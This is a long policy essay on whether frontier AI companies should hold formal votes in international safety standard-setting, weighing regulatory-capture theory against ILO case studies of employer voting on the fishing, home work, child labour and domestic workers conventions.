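# Should frontier AI developers hold formal votes in international safety standard-setting?

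## What a formal vote is, and why it might help or harm

International safety standard-setting for artificial intelligence means writing common rules across countries for how companies build, test and release AI systems. Many of the institutions that would do this are still only proposals. The literature review *International AI Institutions* collected forty-nine proposals for new bodies and left open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or by simple majority. It is also unsettled whether only governments should vote, or also the companies that the rules would bind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already working on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

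A formal vote is the right to have one's approval or rejection of a rule counted. It is separate from the right to speak, comment or draft, and much of the argument is about what a vote adds to these.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Lawmakers need something easier to measure, so California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses computing power. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the state's attorney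 general adjust the definition. Legislators dropped both provisions. In a body where developers vote, a threshold like these would determine which developers could vote, so whoever set it would have considerable power over the body's decisions.

A safety standard is a written requirement on the testing, security, release, monitoring or reporting of a frontier model. For example, a standard could bar developers from releasing a new frontier model until an outside organisation has tested it for dangerous capabilities. The three companies' planned body would test models before deployment, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The Californian statute requires a large developer to publish its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they took part, but it does not prohibit the developer from releasing a model that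 no outsider has examined.

A vote on a testing rule is mostly a vote on its details. These include which testers count as independent, how many weeks they get, whether they can test the model without its safeguards, and whether a bad result blocks the release or only goes into a report.

### Five degrees of participation

Under consultation, officials publish a draft and firms comment on it, but the officials are free to ignore the comments. Observer status lets an outsider see the text while it can still change. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations sometimes turned down a seat on a product-standards committee and asked for the drafts and minutes instead, so that it could step in if the work went badly. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) describes this arrangement, which a firm could also use.

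Drafting is a larger step, because whoever writes the first text chooses what everyone else will argue about, but someone else still decides whether to adopt it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state steps in when the firm fails to enforce them.

Firms hold a formal vote only when they have a minority vote or a veto. Firms with a minority vote can lose, and how often they lose depends on the threshold for passing a rule. Suppose they hold 25 of 100 votes and everybody votes. They need 25 allies to stop a rule that requires a simple majority, nine if it requires two-thirds, and one if it requires three-quarters. Blocking power, the ability to stop a rule alone or with few allies, therefore grows with the threshold even when the firms' number of votes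 stays the same. Firms with a veto need no allies, and under a strict consensus rule a single company may have a veto.

These degrees of participation do not always match a firm's influence. A firm that drafts the text but cannot vote may well shape it more than a firm that casts one of a hundred votes on the finished document.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is one of two long-standing international bodies that give business a formal vote. Founded in 1919 and now a United Nations agency, it sets standards for work on matters such as hours, safety, child labour and the right to organise. Its treaties, called conventions, bind only the states that ratify them. Individual companies have no vote, but delegates from national employers' organisations vote on behalf of employers in general, alongside delegates from governments and trade unions. The ILO calls this system tripartism.

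The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's domain names and makes policy for endings such as .com and .org. Its voters include the companies that the policy binds, namely the registries that run the endings and the registrars that sell names to the public. Both work under contract with ICANN and are usually called contracted parties. Other businesses, such as internet providers and trademark owners, vote in a separate group. *International AI Institutions* lists ICANN among the models that writers have recommended for AI.

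### The case for a vote

Firms know things that officials do not. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which favours private standards for AI over conventional regulation, points out that developers see their systems fail first-hand and learn which remedies work. Governments can hardly hire people with the same knowledge when a new PhD in the field may command $800,000 a year. This is a good argument for including firms in standard-setting, but a weaker one for giving them a vote, since a company can share test results as a drafter or a witness. A vote would be justified on these grounds only if it made firms more candid. They might disclose more if a vote gave them some protection against a majority that used the disclosure against them, but the same protection would let them withhold information until the text suited them.

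Mueller and Yoo also expect firms that help to write a standard to follow it in more than a box-ticking way. They argue for this effect and do not measure it. A possible mechanism comes from game theory, which Ayres and Braithwaite use to model the dealings of a regulator with a firm. The firm can comply or evade; the regulator can cooperate or punish. In a single round each side does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Call the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner *T*, for joint cooperation *R*, for mutual hostility *P*, and for being the exploited side *S*. If both players answer each other tit for tat, cooperation holds only when the weight δ that they put on the next round satisfies

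δ > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and δ > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor δ must exceed two-thirds. δ depends partly on how likely the players think another round is, and a permanent voting seat raises that perceived likelihood. The model is about enforcing existing rules, so it only indirectly supports a vote on the rules themselves.

A vote also gives a developer that dislikes one body's rules a reason to stay, when it might otherwise move to a more lenient body or join none. Mueller and Yoo think firms are less free to leave than this suggests, because a company that left an inclusive forum for a softer standard would risk public anger, and then the legislation it had hoped to avoid. If they are right, a race to the bottom is less likely, but the vote is also less necessary, because the firms would stay without it.

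### The case against

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Nearly every discussion of "regulatory capture" goes back to this article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in it. Stigler thought that established industries seek money from the state less often than control over entry, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who will share it. His examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

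For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a testing rule with a high fixed cost that a few rich developers could afford but that would ruin a newcomer. Mueller and Yoo concede that large firms may shape standards to raise their smaller rivals' costs. Such a rule can look admirably strict, so strictness alone doesn't prove that a standard benefits the public.

Firms can also use a vote to weaken a standard. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which organised firms make a rule less demanding than the public interest would recommend, and they think this has been the more typical pattern in recent decades. In a standard for third-party testing, it might mean a loose definition of independence, a test period of a few days, and no consequence for failure beyond a report. Firms that can block a standard can get such terms without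 persuading anyone of their merits, because the other members must choose between a weak standard and none. Firms that prefer the status quo can also delay agreement, since they can keep releasing models while the talks continue.

The airlines and truckers Stigler described influenced the commissions that regulated them without having formal votes on those commissions. He set out to explain how small groups get what they want from a democracy even when they don't control most of the votes. So denying firms a vote would not by itself prevent capture. But a formal vote gives firms a power they hold by right and can use to protect the vote itself. If changing the body's charter takes a two-thirds majority, firms that together hold 34 of 100 votes can block any change that would take their votes away.

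Ayres and Braithwaite take the danger seriously without wanting to keep firms at a distance. They start from Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, and less likely to prosecute them, when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors repeatedly met the same companies, and when many inspectors came from the industry. These conditions favor trust and corrupt bargains equally. Frontier AI nearly meets them, because it has only a handful of developers and few experts work outside the industry.

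Their model also implies, surprisingly, that some capture is desirable. If a regulator gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own, then with the payoffs used above, its immediate gain is 2 − 5α from punishing a firm that complies and 1 − 5α from punishing a firm that cheats. Giving some weight to the firm's payoff therefore reduces the temptation to punish compliant firms, but it also weakens the incentive to punish cheats. With these numbers, the incentive to punish cheats disappears at α = 0.2, before the temptation to punish compliant firms disappears at α = 0.4.

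Their remedy is to add a public-interest group that would receive all the information the regulator has, join the negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to bring a case against the firm. The group could punish a firm directly, or expose a regulator who lets the firm off. Firms can capture such a group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups ready to displace it. This is tripartism in a different sense from the ILO's. None of these three powers is a vote on a rule. The scheme is meant for carrying out rules that are already settled, and they thought a single group was too narrow a basis for making rules. The two senses overlap in trade unions, which Ayres and Braithwaite count among their public-interest groups. They call their case "purely theoretical", and they expect the arrangement to fail where the weaker side has no power base or information of its own. That condition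 matters a great deal for AI, because it is far from obvious who would play the part of the unions.

### Three tests

The history of a voting body can support or undermine claims made by both sides. The first test is content, meaning whether the firms' vote changed what the rule requires, and in which direction. Evidence for this can come from successive drafts, written demands and recorded votes. The second is compliance, meaning whether firms and governments followed the rule more closely because firms had voted on it. This should be judged by their behaviour, since a signature or ratification is only a promise. The third is entrenchment, meaning whether the vote made the firms' position harder to undo. The evidence here is who can amend the voting rules and what happened when someone tried.

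A weak rule is not enough to show that the rule-maker has been captured, though the content test makes that inference easy. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the intent and action of the industry itself. Showing capture therefore requires three things, none of which a weak rule provides on its own: an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, a shift of policy away from that interest, and deliberate industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

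Rules can be weak even when developers have no vote. California's legislature dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, from SB 53 to address what the California Assembly analysis calls "opposition concerns", and no developer has a vote in that legislature. Officials may also rely on industry because a subject is complicated. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter summarise work by Nolan McCarty in which a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest still ends up with industry-friendly rules because it needs the industry's information. In that work, the result may still be better than either a ban or no regulation. Moss and Carpenter also cite the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, long treated as a textbook case of capture by established broadcasters. The historical record contains essentially no evidence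 that the broadcasters applied improper pressure, and listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farms had more trucks, where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these factors accounted for about half the variation among the 48 states. The pattern is consistent with railway pressure on the states. But Carpenter objects in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that such correlations may equally reflect ordinary representation, or a point on which industry and the public happen to want the same thing.

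Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when industry influence reduces a rule's value so much that the public would be better off without the rule. In the simplest case, this happens when the rule's costs plus the value lost to industry influence exceed its benefits. If a testing rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 30, and the firms' amendments remove 40 of its value, the public still gains 30 and the capture is weak. If the amendments remove 80, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule. A finding that votes weakened a standard therefore doesn't show whether the weakened standard was worth having, which may be the more important question for anyone designing an AI body.

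*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding and notes that they can offer hardly any case that indisputably meets it. The criticism seems fair, so a failure to prove capture should not be taken to show that none occurred. For the three tests, it is more useful to require only evidence that the vote changed the text, whether or not anyone can prove what the public interest required.

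Even that lower standard is hard to meet, because there is seldom a version of the same body without the firms' votes to compare against. Employers have voted at the ILO since it began, so we can't observe how it would work if they only advised. Carpenter and Moss accept that students of regulation can rarely get the causal proof that a randomised experiment gives. A partial substitute is to remove the firms' votes from the recorded vote and see whether the outcome changes. This detects only influence on the final vote. Negotiators who know that they will need the employers' support may soften a text months earlier, and the final tally then shows broad agreement and no sign of pressure.

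Comparing bodies where firms vote with bodies where firms negotiate but officials decide helps somewhat, although the bodies also differ in subject and membership. Founders may also have given firms a vote in fields where they doubted that a rule would hold without the firms' consent. Poor compliance in such a body might then reflect the difficulty of the field more than any effect of the vote. Better evidence comes from within a single negotiation, where one can compare a draft with the firms' written objections and the revised text, and see who had to agree to the change.

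## The fishing convention of 2005 and 2007: how employers vote at the ILO

In June 2005 the ILO's annual conference voted on a new treaty for the world's fishing crews, which failed after employers abstained. Two years later the conference adopted a revised version with the employers' support. The two votes and the changes between them show unusually clearly what employers can get with their votes. The ILO's voting rules help explain why the treaty failed the first time.

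### Who votes, and how many votes it takes

Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the International Labour Conference. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, every delegate votes individually, so their votes can cancel each other out. In 2007 South Korea's government voted for the fishing treaty and the Korean employers' delegate voted against it.

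Governments nominate the employer and worker delegates, but the ILO constitution requires them to choose people in agreement with the organisations "most representative of employers or workpeople" in the country (Overheid.nl, 2015). The conference can reject a delegate chosen any other way by two-thirds of the votes cast. A fishing company that wants to influence the vote therefore has to persuade a national employers' organisation, most of whose members have no connection to fishing. Companies can be more directly involved in the drafting, because technical experts often stand in for delegates in committee. The employers' lead negotiator on fishing in 2005, Rose Karikari Anang, represented Ghana's industrial fishing vessels.

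Adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast for and against. The ILO has 187 member states, so full delegations would have 748 votes, with 374 for governments and 187 each for employers and workers. If everybody votes, a convention needs 499 votes in favor, and 250 votes against will block it. Employers voting together would therefore need another 63 votes to block a convention. If all the workers vote in favor, those votes would have to come from about a sixth of the government delegates.

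The unions have the same power, which limits what employers can do with theirs. To adopt a text that every worker delegate opposed, employers would need 312 of the 374 government votes.

A vote also needs a quorum. According to the economist Bernhard Boockmann in *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*, a vote is valid only if the votes for and against add up to at least half the number of delegates attending the conference and entitled to vote. Abstentions do not count towards that total. Registered delegates who skip the vote do not count towards it either, but they still raise the number required. Abstaining can therefore defeat a convention that hardly anyone votes against.

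If all 748 delegates were in the room, abstaining would be a poor tactic, because blocking the convention would take 375 abstentions but only 250 no votes. Suppose instead that *A* of the *N* registered delegates miss the vote for unrelated reasons, and that everyone else except the opponents votes yes. Blocking the convention then takes more than (*N* − *A*)/3 no votes or more than *N*/2 − *A* abstentions. The number of abstentions needed is smaller when *A* is greater than *N*/4, that is, when more than a quarter of the delegates are missing.

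Most of the bargaining happens earlier. The International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, writes a draft, and a committee usually goes through it at two successive conferences. Any committee member can propose amendments. Committees decide by simple majority, and they weight votes so that governments, workers and employers count equally whatever their numbers. In a committee of 60 government, 40 worker and 30 employer members, for instance, a government member would have two votes, a worker three and an employer four, which gives each group 120. Employers hold a third of the votes on the wording of a convention but only a quarter on its adoption. With just over half of the government members on their side, either employers or workers can carry an amendment that the whole of the other group opposes.

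### Why the founders gave employers a vote

The arrangement dates from 1919, when a committee of the peace conference drafted the ILO's constitution as part of the Treaty of Versailles. According to Boockmann, trade unionists, governments and some philanthropic employers had long worried that a country that improved working conditions on its own would lose markets to countries that did not. The Russian Revolution added urgency, and the constitution's preamble declared that lasting peace depended on social justice.

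These aims probably also explain the choice of voters. A rule on working hours affects every employer in a country, so a delegate from one company or industry would have represented very few of them. National organisations could represent employers more broadly, and they already negotiated with national unions. Founders who feared revolution had good reason to give organised workers a vote, and they would then have found it hard to refuse employers one.

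The ILO's founders disagreed about whether adopting a convention should bind member states. The French and Italian delegations wanted conventions adopted by a qualified majority to bind all members automatically, while the Americans wanted instruments that bound nobody. As a compromise, the conference adopts conventions by a two-thirds majority and each state then decides whether to ratify. The employers' vote therefore matters less, because employers who lose in Geneva can still oppose ratification at home.

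The system also assumes that employer delegates are independent of their governments, which was doubtful in the communist states. Boockmann found that no government, employer or worker delegate from the Eastern bloc voted against any convention between 1960 and 1989. In the late 1970s the ILO introduced secret ballots so that union and employer delegates could vote more freely. But the rules don't allow a secret ballot when a decision needs a two-thirds majority, so every vote on a convention is on the public record.

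### How employers usually vote

Boockmann used that record to study the final votes on all 67 conventions that the ILO adopted from 1960 to 1997. Employer delegates voted no about ten per cent of the time. Worker delegates almost never did, and government delegates rarely did, preferring to abstain when they had doubts.

A delegate's group predicted the vote much better than the delegate's country. Boockmann used a chi-squared test, which gives a higher number the more the groups' voting differs. The result was 2,332 for the three delegate groups and 188 for three groups of countries (industrialised democracies, the Eastern bloc and the rest). The comparison by country stops in 1989, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very wide. Delegates from rich democracies and from developing countries voted in much the same way.

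Votes against were also concentrated in certain subjects, mainly working conditions other than health and safety and, to a lesser degree, employment policy. Boockmann also counted 3,026 votes in 125 committees and found about one fewer vote per sitting on health and safety than on other working conditions. His regression explained little of the variation, so this is weak evidence that employers and unions fight less over safety than over hours or contracts.

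Employers lost some votes. In the 1990s the share of no votes among all delegates rose to five per cent, and Boockmann traces the rise to two conventions that the conference nonetheless adopted, one on workers' claims against insolvent employers and one on part-time work. Every convention that came to a final vote in those 37 years passed, though employers may already have won concessions in committee.

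For 25 of the votes, Boockmann could also work out how many registered delegates had not voted. Non-voting was most common on conventions for particular groups of workers, such as seafarers and fishermen, although few delegates voted against these conventions. He suspects a lack of interest more than tactics. A delegate who represents all of a country's employers may not care about fishing boats, but under the quorum rule, not voting helps those who want the convention to fail.

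### One vote short

The ILO's older fishing conventions, from 1959 and 1966, covered about 10 per cent of the industry's workers, according to Down To Earth's *Tactless fisherfolk 'pactless'* (2005), and the new treaty would have covered more than 90 per cent. A committee discussed it in 2004 and 2005 and approved the draft without a vote. Its reporter told the conference he was confident of a unanimous result. The next day, as Sebastian Mathew reports in *A Lost Opportunity*, 288 delegates voted for the treaty and 8 against. The vote was invalid because the total was one short of the quorum of 297. The ITF's *ILO Fisheries vote 'a victory for embattled crews'*, a statement by the international transport unions' federation, gives the same margin.

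Brightmine's *ILO Conference debates global employment issues* instead attributes the failure to a missed two-thirds majority, with 290 votes needed and 288 in favour, and reports 139 abstentions. The 290 figure is two-thirds of 435, the total of yes votes, no votes and abstentions. But the ILO does not count abstentions as votes cast, so the treaty had 97 per cent support among those who voted and failed only because the vote lacked a quorum.

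A quorum of 297 implies 593 or 594 registered delegates. About 158 of them, slightly more than a quarter, neither voted nor declared an abstention. At that level, blocking a treaty takes fewer abstentions than no votes. With 435 delegates taking part, 139 abstentions were just enough to prevent a quorum, while voting the treaty down would have taken 146 noes. But if one of the abstainers had voted no, the quorum would have been met and the conference would have adopted the treaty by 288 to 9.

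Employers from both rich and poor countries abstained, but they needed governments to abstain too. Mathew counts 25 developing-country governments among the abstainers, including China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, and also lists Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. If both delegates from each of these 29 governments abstained, they accounted for 58 of the 139 abstentions.

Even so, the outcome depended on the employers' seats. If employers made up a quarter of the delegates, removing them would have left about 445 delegates and a quorum of about 223. The yes votes alone would have met that quorum, even if as many as 65 of the 288 had come from employers.

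Anang called the draft prescriptive and inflexible, suited to rich countries and irrelevant to most small-scale fishers in poor ones. According to Brightmine, employers also feared that few states would ratify it. Mathew thinks that the owners of large vessels were using small boats as an excuse to avoid binding duties. He is not neutral, since he works for the International Collective in Support of Fishworkers (ICSF), which campaigned for the treaty. But he has some evidence, because small-scale fishers' representatives from Chile, India and Senegal who spoke at an ICSF meeting two days before the vote wanted the treaty. *Well-balanced, timely and relevant* (2005), ICSF's statement to the conference, praised the draft for being flexible towards small boats and stricter towards large ones.

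Some of the governments' objections had little to do with the employers' case. Japan objected to the stricter rules on crew accommodation and the conversion from vessel length to tonnage, and it thought ten ratifications too few to bring the treaty into force. China, Indonesia and South Korea seem to have shared its doubts about tonnage. Other governments worried about setting a precedent for other industries, or about how a federal state could apply the treaty.

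ICSF's editorial *The Price Of Imprudence* doubted that a text approved in committee had ever before failed for lack of a quorum. No convention had failed this way since 1960, but Boockmann records that two recommendations, the ILO's non-binding instruments, did in 1961 and 1962.

The ILO had agreed to close this route in 1986, when its conference adopted a constitutional amendment, on a proposal from the worker delegates, to count declared abstentions towards the quorum. Under that rule, the 2005 vote would have had 435 delegates towards a quorum of 297, and the treaty would have passed if it also met a separate minimum of yes votes that the reform planned. The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states, and it was still not in force in August 2025, according to a list that the ILO (2025) sent to Estonia's government.

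Employers have no vote on ratification, so this does not show them protecting their own power. The same reform would abolish the permanent seats that ten major industrial states hold on the ILO's Governing Body, its executive council, which gives those governments their own reason not to ratify it. The employers' right to vote is harder to remove than the quorum rule, because an amendment must first win two-thirds of the vote at the conference, where employers vote on it.

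### What changed by 2007

In November 2005 the Governing Body put fishing back on the agenda for June 2007 (UN Atlas of the Oceans, *Fishing Safety at Sea*). Employers and unions met at a round table in December 2006 and arrived at the conference with an agreed package of changes. The committee kept most of the 2005 text. Its members proposed more than eighty amendments and sub-amendments, but major ones got little support. Mathew describes the important changes in a second report, *Work in Fishing Convention*, and the extent of some of them is clear from the adopted text, the ILO's *Convention (No.188) concerning Work in the Fishing Sector* (2007).

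Crew accommodation drew more amendments than any other subject. The requirements depend on a vessel's length, with thresholds at 15, 24 and 45 metres, but a government may measure by tonnage instead. The 2007 text relaxed the conversion between the two, as Japan had wanted. With invented figures, if the draft had treated 200 tons as equal to 24 metres and the revision raised this to 300, a 250-ton vessel would no longer fall in the stricter class. Employers, unions and several governments, most of them Asian, proposed the change together, arguing that it suited the build of Asian vessels. Crews on some of those vessels lost protection, but the loss is limited because Article 5 lets governments use tonnage only for specified paragraphs on accommodation, so shipowners cannot use it to avoid the rules on rest or medical certificates.

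Mathew considers "progressive implementation" the most significant change. Article 4 lets a state with weak infrastructure or institutions phase in certain duties under its own plan. These duties cover medical certificates, crew lists, written work agreements, risk evaluation, and protection for work-related sickness, injury and death. The article sets no deadline, but the state must explain its reasons to the ILO, report what employers and unions think of them, and later report on its progress.

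Mathew's summary makes this sound broader than it is because it lists the qualifying conditions as alternatives, while the adopted text requires a vessel to meet all of them. The state cannot delay these duties for any vessel that is 24 metres or longer, stays at sea for more than seven days, normally works more than 200 nautical miles out or beyond the continental shelf, or is subject to inspection in foreign ports under the treaty. The distant-water ships with the worst reputation for abusing migrant crews therefore get no extra time.

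The effect on small boats is harder to judge. Article 3 separately allows a state to exclude limited categories of vessels or fishers where applying the treaty raises special problems, and the 2005 draft had also contained exemptions. A government that would have excluded its small boats might now include them with a delay, which would be better for their crews. But a government that would have applied the duties at once can now put them off for years. ICSF supported the revised treaty and warned the conference about this kind of delay.

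The 2007 revision also loosened the rules on rest. Fishers on vessels at sea for more than three days must get at least ten hours' rest in any 24 and 77 hours in any seven days, but the revision gave skippers some flexibility to suspend this schedule in an emergency. Under Article 14, emergencies include threats to the immediate safety of the ship, the people on board or the catch, and the crew must get adequate rest once the situation is normal again. Governments also wanted the treaty to match the ILO's 2006 convention for merchant seafarers, so not every such change was a concession to vessel owners.

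One change may have helped crews. The new text recognised private employment agencies as distinct from traditional recruitment services to regulate them, but it kept the vessel owner ultimately responsible for all the treaty's obligations.

On 14 June 2007 the conference adopted the treaty by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions and a quorum of 296. Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* gives the same figures. The employers of South Korea and Fiji cast the two votes against. China, India, Japan and the United States, which had abstained in 2005, voted in favour.

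The delay weakened the convention somewhat on paper. Crews of small boats in poorer countries may wait longer for a written contract or protection against injury, and some larger vessels face easier accommodation rules. Employers deserve only part of the blame or credit, because *Understanding the Work in Fishing Convention, 2007* (2007), a guide ICSF published after the vote, attributes the changes to some member states as well as to the employers' group. The relaxed tonnage rule addresses Japan's complaint, while progressive implementation comes closest to addressing Anang's complaint about inflexibility.

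Supporters of the revision hoped that a more flexible treaty would win more ratifications. So far there is little evidence that it has. The treaty came into force only in 2017. According to the list in the encyclopedia article *Work in Fishing Convention, 2007*, the United States, Vietnam and Sri Lanka, which voted for the treaty in 2007 but not in 2005, had still not ratified it in February 2026. Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand had, but their governments had already voted for the stricter draft in 2005.

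## The home work and child labour conventions: whether employers' support brings compliance

Employers' support did not visibly speed ratification of the revised fishing treaty, but it seems to have mattered for two other ILO conventions. In 1996 the conference adopted a treaty on home work that most employers declined to support, and thirteen states have ratified it. In 1999 the conference unanimously adopted a treaty on the worst forms of child labour, and all 187 member states have ratified it.

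Employers' agreement to a rule does not by itself show that the rule will work better, because adoption, ratification and observance are separate. At the ILO, employers vote only on adoption. Observance is what governments and employers do in practice, and a state can ratify a treaty and ignore it, or follow its rules without ratifying. If an AI body's standards bound developers directly, there would be no ratification stage, so the evidence on observance matters most for AI, although there is less of it than there is on adoption or ratification.

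### Two votes, three years apart

Convention No. 177 covers people who make goods at home for firms or their intermediaries. They usually earn a low piece rate, according to WIEGO, a network that supports informal workers. The ILO's *Home Work Convention, 1996 and Recommendation Concerning Home Work* (1997) records that the conference adopted the convention by 246 votes to 14, with 152 abstentions.

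These totals do not separate the three groups, but they show that employers were not the only delegates who opposed the treaty or abstained. The 260 votes for and against met the quorum of half the registered delegates, so there were at most 520 delegates. If a quarter of them were employers, there were at most 130 employers among the 166 delegates who opposed or abstained. At least 36 must have come from the other groups, probably mostly from governments, since worker delegates almost never withhold support.

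Cost probably explains much of the employers' resistance. Home work falls under working conditions, the subject on which delegates have most often voted against treaties. The ILO's *Convention (No.177) concerning Home Work* (1996) aims, according to its preamble, to improve how general labour standards apply to home workers. Firms that pay low piece rates would lose part of their savings if home workers gained the protections of other employees. Some delegates also seem to have objected more to a binding treaty than to standards on home work, since the accompanying non-binding recommendation won 303 votes, 57 more than the treaty.

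Many governments that voted for the treaty never ratified it. If there were at most 130 worker delegates and hardly any employers voted yes, about 116 of the yes votes came from the governments of at least 58 countries. Overheid.nl's *Convention concerning home work*, a Dutch government treaty list, shows thirteen parties, ten of them European. The latest is Spain, which joined in 2022.

Convention No. 182 covers child slavery, child prostitution, the use of children in crime, and work likely to harm them. Humanium's *Convention 182 on The Worst Forms of Child Labour, 1999* reports that the vote was unanimous and that the treaty was prompted by an ILO estimate that more than 250 million children aged 5 to 14 were working, over 70 per cent of them in dangerous conditions.

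Organised employers had little reason to defend such practices. The treaty also left the more contentious question of a general minimum working age to a 1973 convention, which it was meant to complement, according to its preamble (ILO, 1999). Employers kept some influence where the definition could have cost legitimate businesses money. Under Article 4 of the ILO's *C182 Worst Forms of Child Labour Convention 1999* (1999), national authorities must consult employers' and workers' organisations when they identify where hazardous work exists and revise the list of hazardous jobs.

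The negotiators also worked for unanimity. Boockmann quotes a South African employers' delegate who was vice-chair of the committee that discussed the draft in 1998. By his account, delegates held back their positions until they had made a genuine attempt at consensus, and they tested compromises off the record. Employers therefore voted yes partly because of the text itself. A treaty that is easy for employers to accept is likely to be easy for governments to ratify too, so employers' support and ratification can be correlated even if the employers' vote doesn't cause governments to ratify.

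### Why the contrast does not settle the matter

The two treaties differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether employers' support brings compliance. Few governments want to explain to voters why they have not ratified a ban on child slavery, while most voters have never heard of the home work treaty. The ILO also made No. 182 one of its fundamental conventions and campaigned for every member to ratify it, but made no comparable effort for No. 177.

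Both treaties' ratification rates are far from the norm. Boockmann estimated that a state that had been a member throughout had a 16.6 per cent chance of having ratified a convention ten years after its adoption, and a 25.3 per cent chance after 25 years. The home work treaty, ratified by 7 per cent of members after thirty years, is well below this, and the child labour treaty is far above it. Raw counts also depend on events unrelated to a treaty's merits. For example, 62 of the 205 ratifications that the ILO received in 1978 came from newly independent Djibouti.

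States also influence each other's decisions to ratify. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Why do states commit to international labour standards?*, studied seven core conventions across 187 countries and 40 years, using a statistical model that allows one state's decision to depend on others'. They found some evidence that states follow their trade rivals and stronger evidence that they follow countries they regard as peers. A treaty can therefore gain ratifications partly because it already has many, and a small early lead over another treaty could become very large.

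The 2011 convention on domestic workers, No. 189, is a useful third case because employers were divided. Its protections for cleaners, nannies and other household staff include a full day of rest each week. According to IUF's *ILO adopts Domestic Workers Convention*, a statement by an international union federation, the vote was 396 to 16 with 63 abstentions, and fifteen of the votes against came from employers. The federation complains that employers constantly tried to block discussion the year before, and credits a new employers' spokesperson with making the second round more constructive.

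Most of the abstentions also came from employers. The news agency IPS (2011) names eight governments that abstained and indicates that only one workers' delegate failed to vote in favour. Eight governments have at most sixteen votes, so at least 46 of the 63 abstainers must have been employers. Including the fifteen who voted no, at least 61 employers withheld support. Such divisions are common. Koenig-Archibugi, in *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations*, examined 159 ILO votes from 1966 to 2006 and found that workers' delegates voted very cohesively, while employers were more often split.

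About forty states have ratified No. 189, including Angola and Côte d'Ivoire in 2025, according to Global Fairness Initiative's *Fairness Quarterly Quiz* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of the ILO's members in fifteen years, close to Boockmann's average. So a treaty that many employers refused to support has spread at an ordinary pace, while the home work treaty has barely spread. Domestic politics may explain some cases. Antigua and Barbuda ratified the home work treaty in 2021, and UNHCR's *ILO Convention C189* gives the same year for its acceptance of the domestic workers treaty, so the government seems to have approved several treaties at once.

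### What speeds ratification

Larger samples allow a better test. *Bayesian estimation of Cox models with non-nested random effects* (Boockmann, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2009) checked whether a country ratifies a treaty more slowly when its own employers' delegate voted against it or abstained. The study followed 80 developing countries and the 29 conventions that the ILO adopted between 1975 and 1995. Twenty-six of the countries ratified none of the conventions, and the rest made 228 ratifications, on average eight years after adoption.

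The method estimates a hazard, which here means the rate at which states that have not yet ratified a treaty do so at a given time after its adoption. For country *i* and convention *j*, the fullest version of the model is

λ*ᵢⱼ*(*t*) = ξ*ᵢ* ψ*ⱼ* λ₀(*t*) exp(β′*xᵢⱼ*(*t*)).

The baseline rate λ₀ depends only on the time since adoption. The term ξ*ᵢ* adjusts it for countries that ratify readily or reluctantly for unmeasured reasons, and ψ*ⱼ* does the same for conventions that are unusually easy or hard to ratify. The measured factors *x* include income, democracy, foreign aid and the votes of the country's government and employers. If β is the coefficient on the employers' vote, their opposition multiplies the rate of ratification by exp(β), so a value of exp(β) below 1 would mean slower ratification.

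| Version of the model | Ratification rate when employers opposed or abstained, relative to when they voted yes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured differences | 0.86 | 0.57 to 1.32 |
| Unmeasured differences between countries | 1.28 | 0.87 to 1.97 |
| Unmeasured differences between countries and between conventions | 1.46 | 1.01 to 2.20 |

None of the versions clearly shows that ratification slows when employers withhold support. In the last version, which fits the data best by the researchers' own test, countries ratified 46 per cent faster where their employers had withheld support, though the interval only just excludes no effect. Boockmann and colleagues suggest that this is because employers tend to oppose the most advanced standards, and unions then campaign hardest for them. When they estimated the same model by conventional methods, the figure fell to 27 per cent, with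 an interval from 14 per cent slower to 88 per cent faster. An earlier study of the same data also found no significant effect. The safest reading is that employers' opposition makes little difference to ratification, and that the evidence that it speeds ratification is weak.

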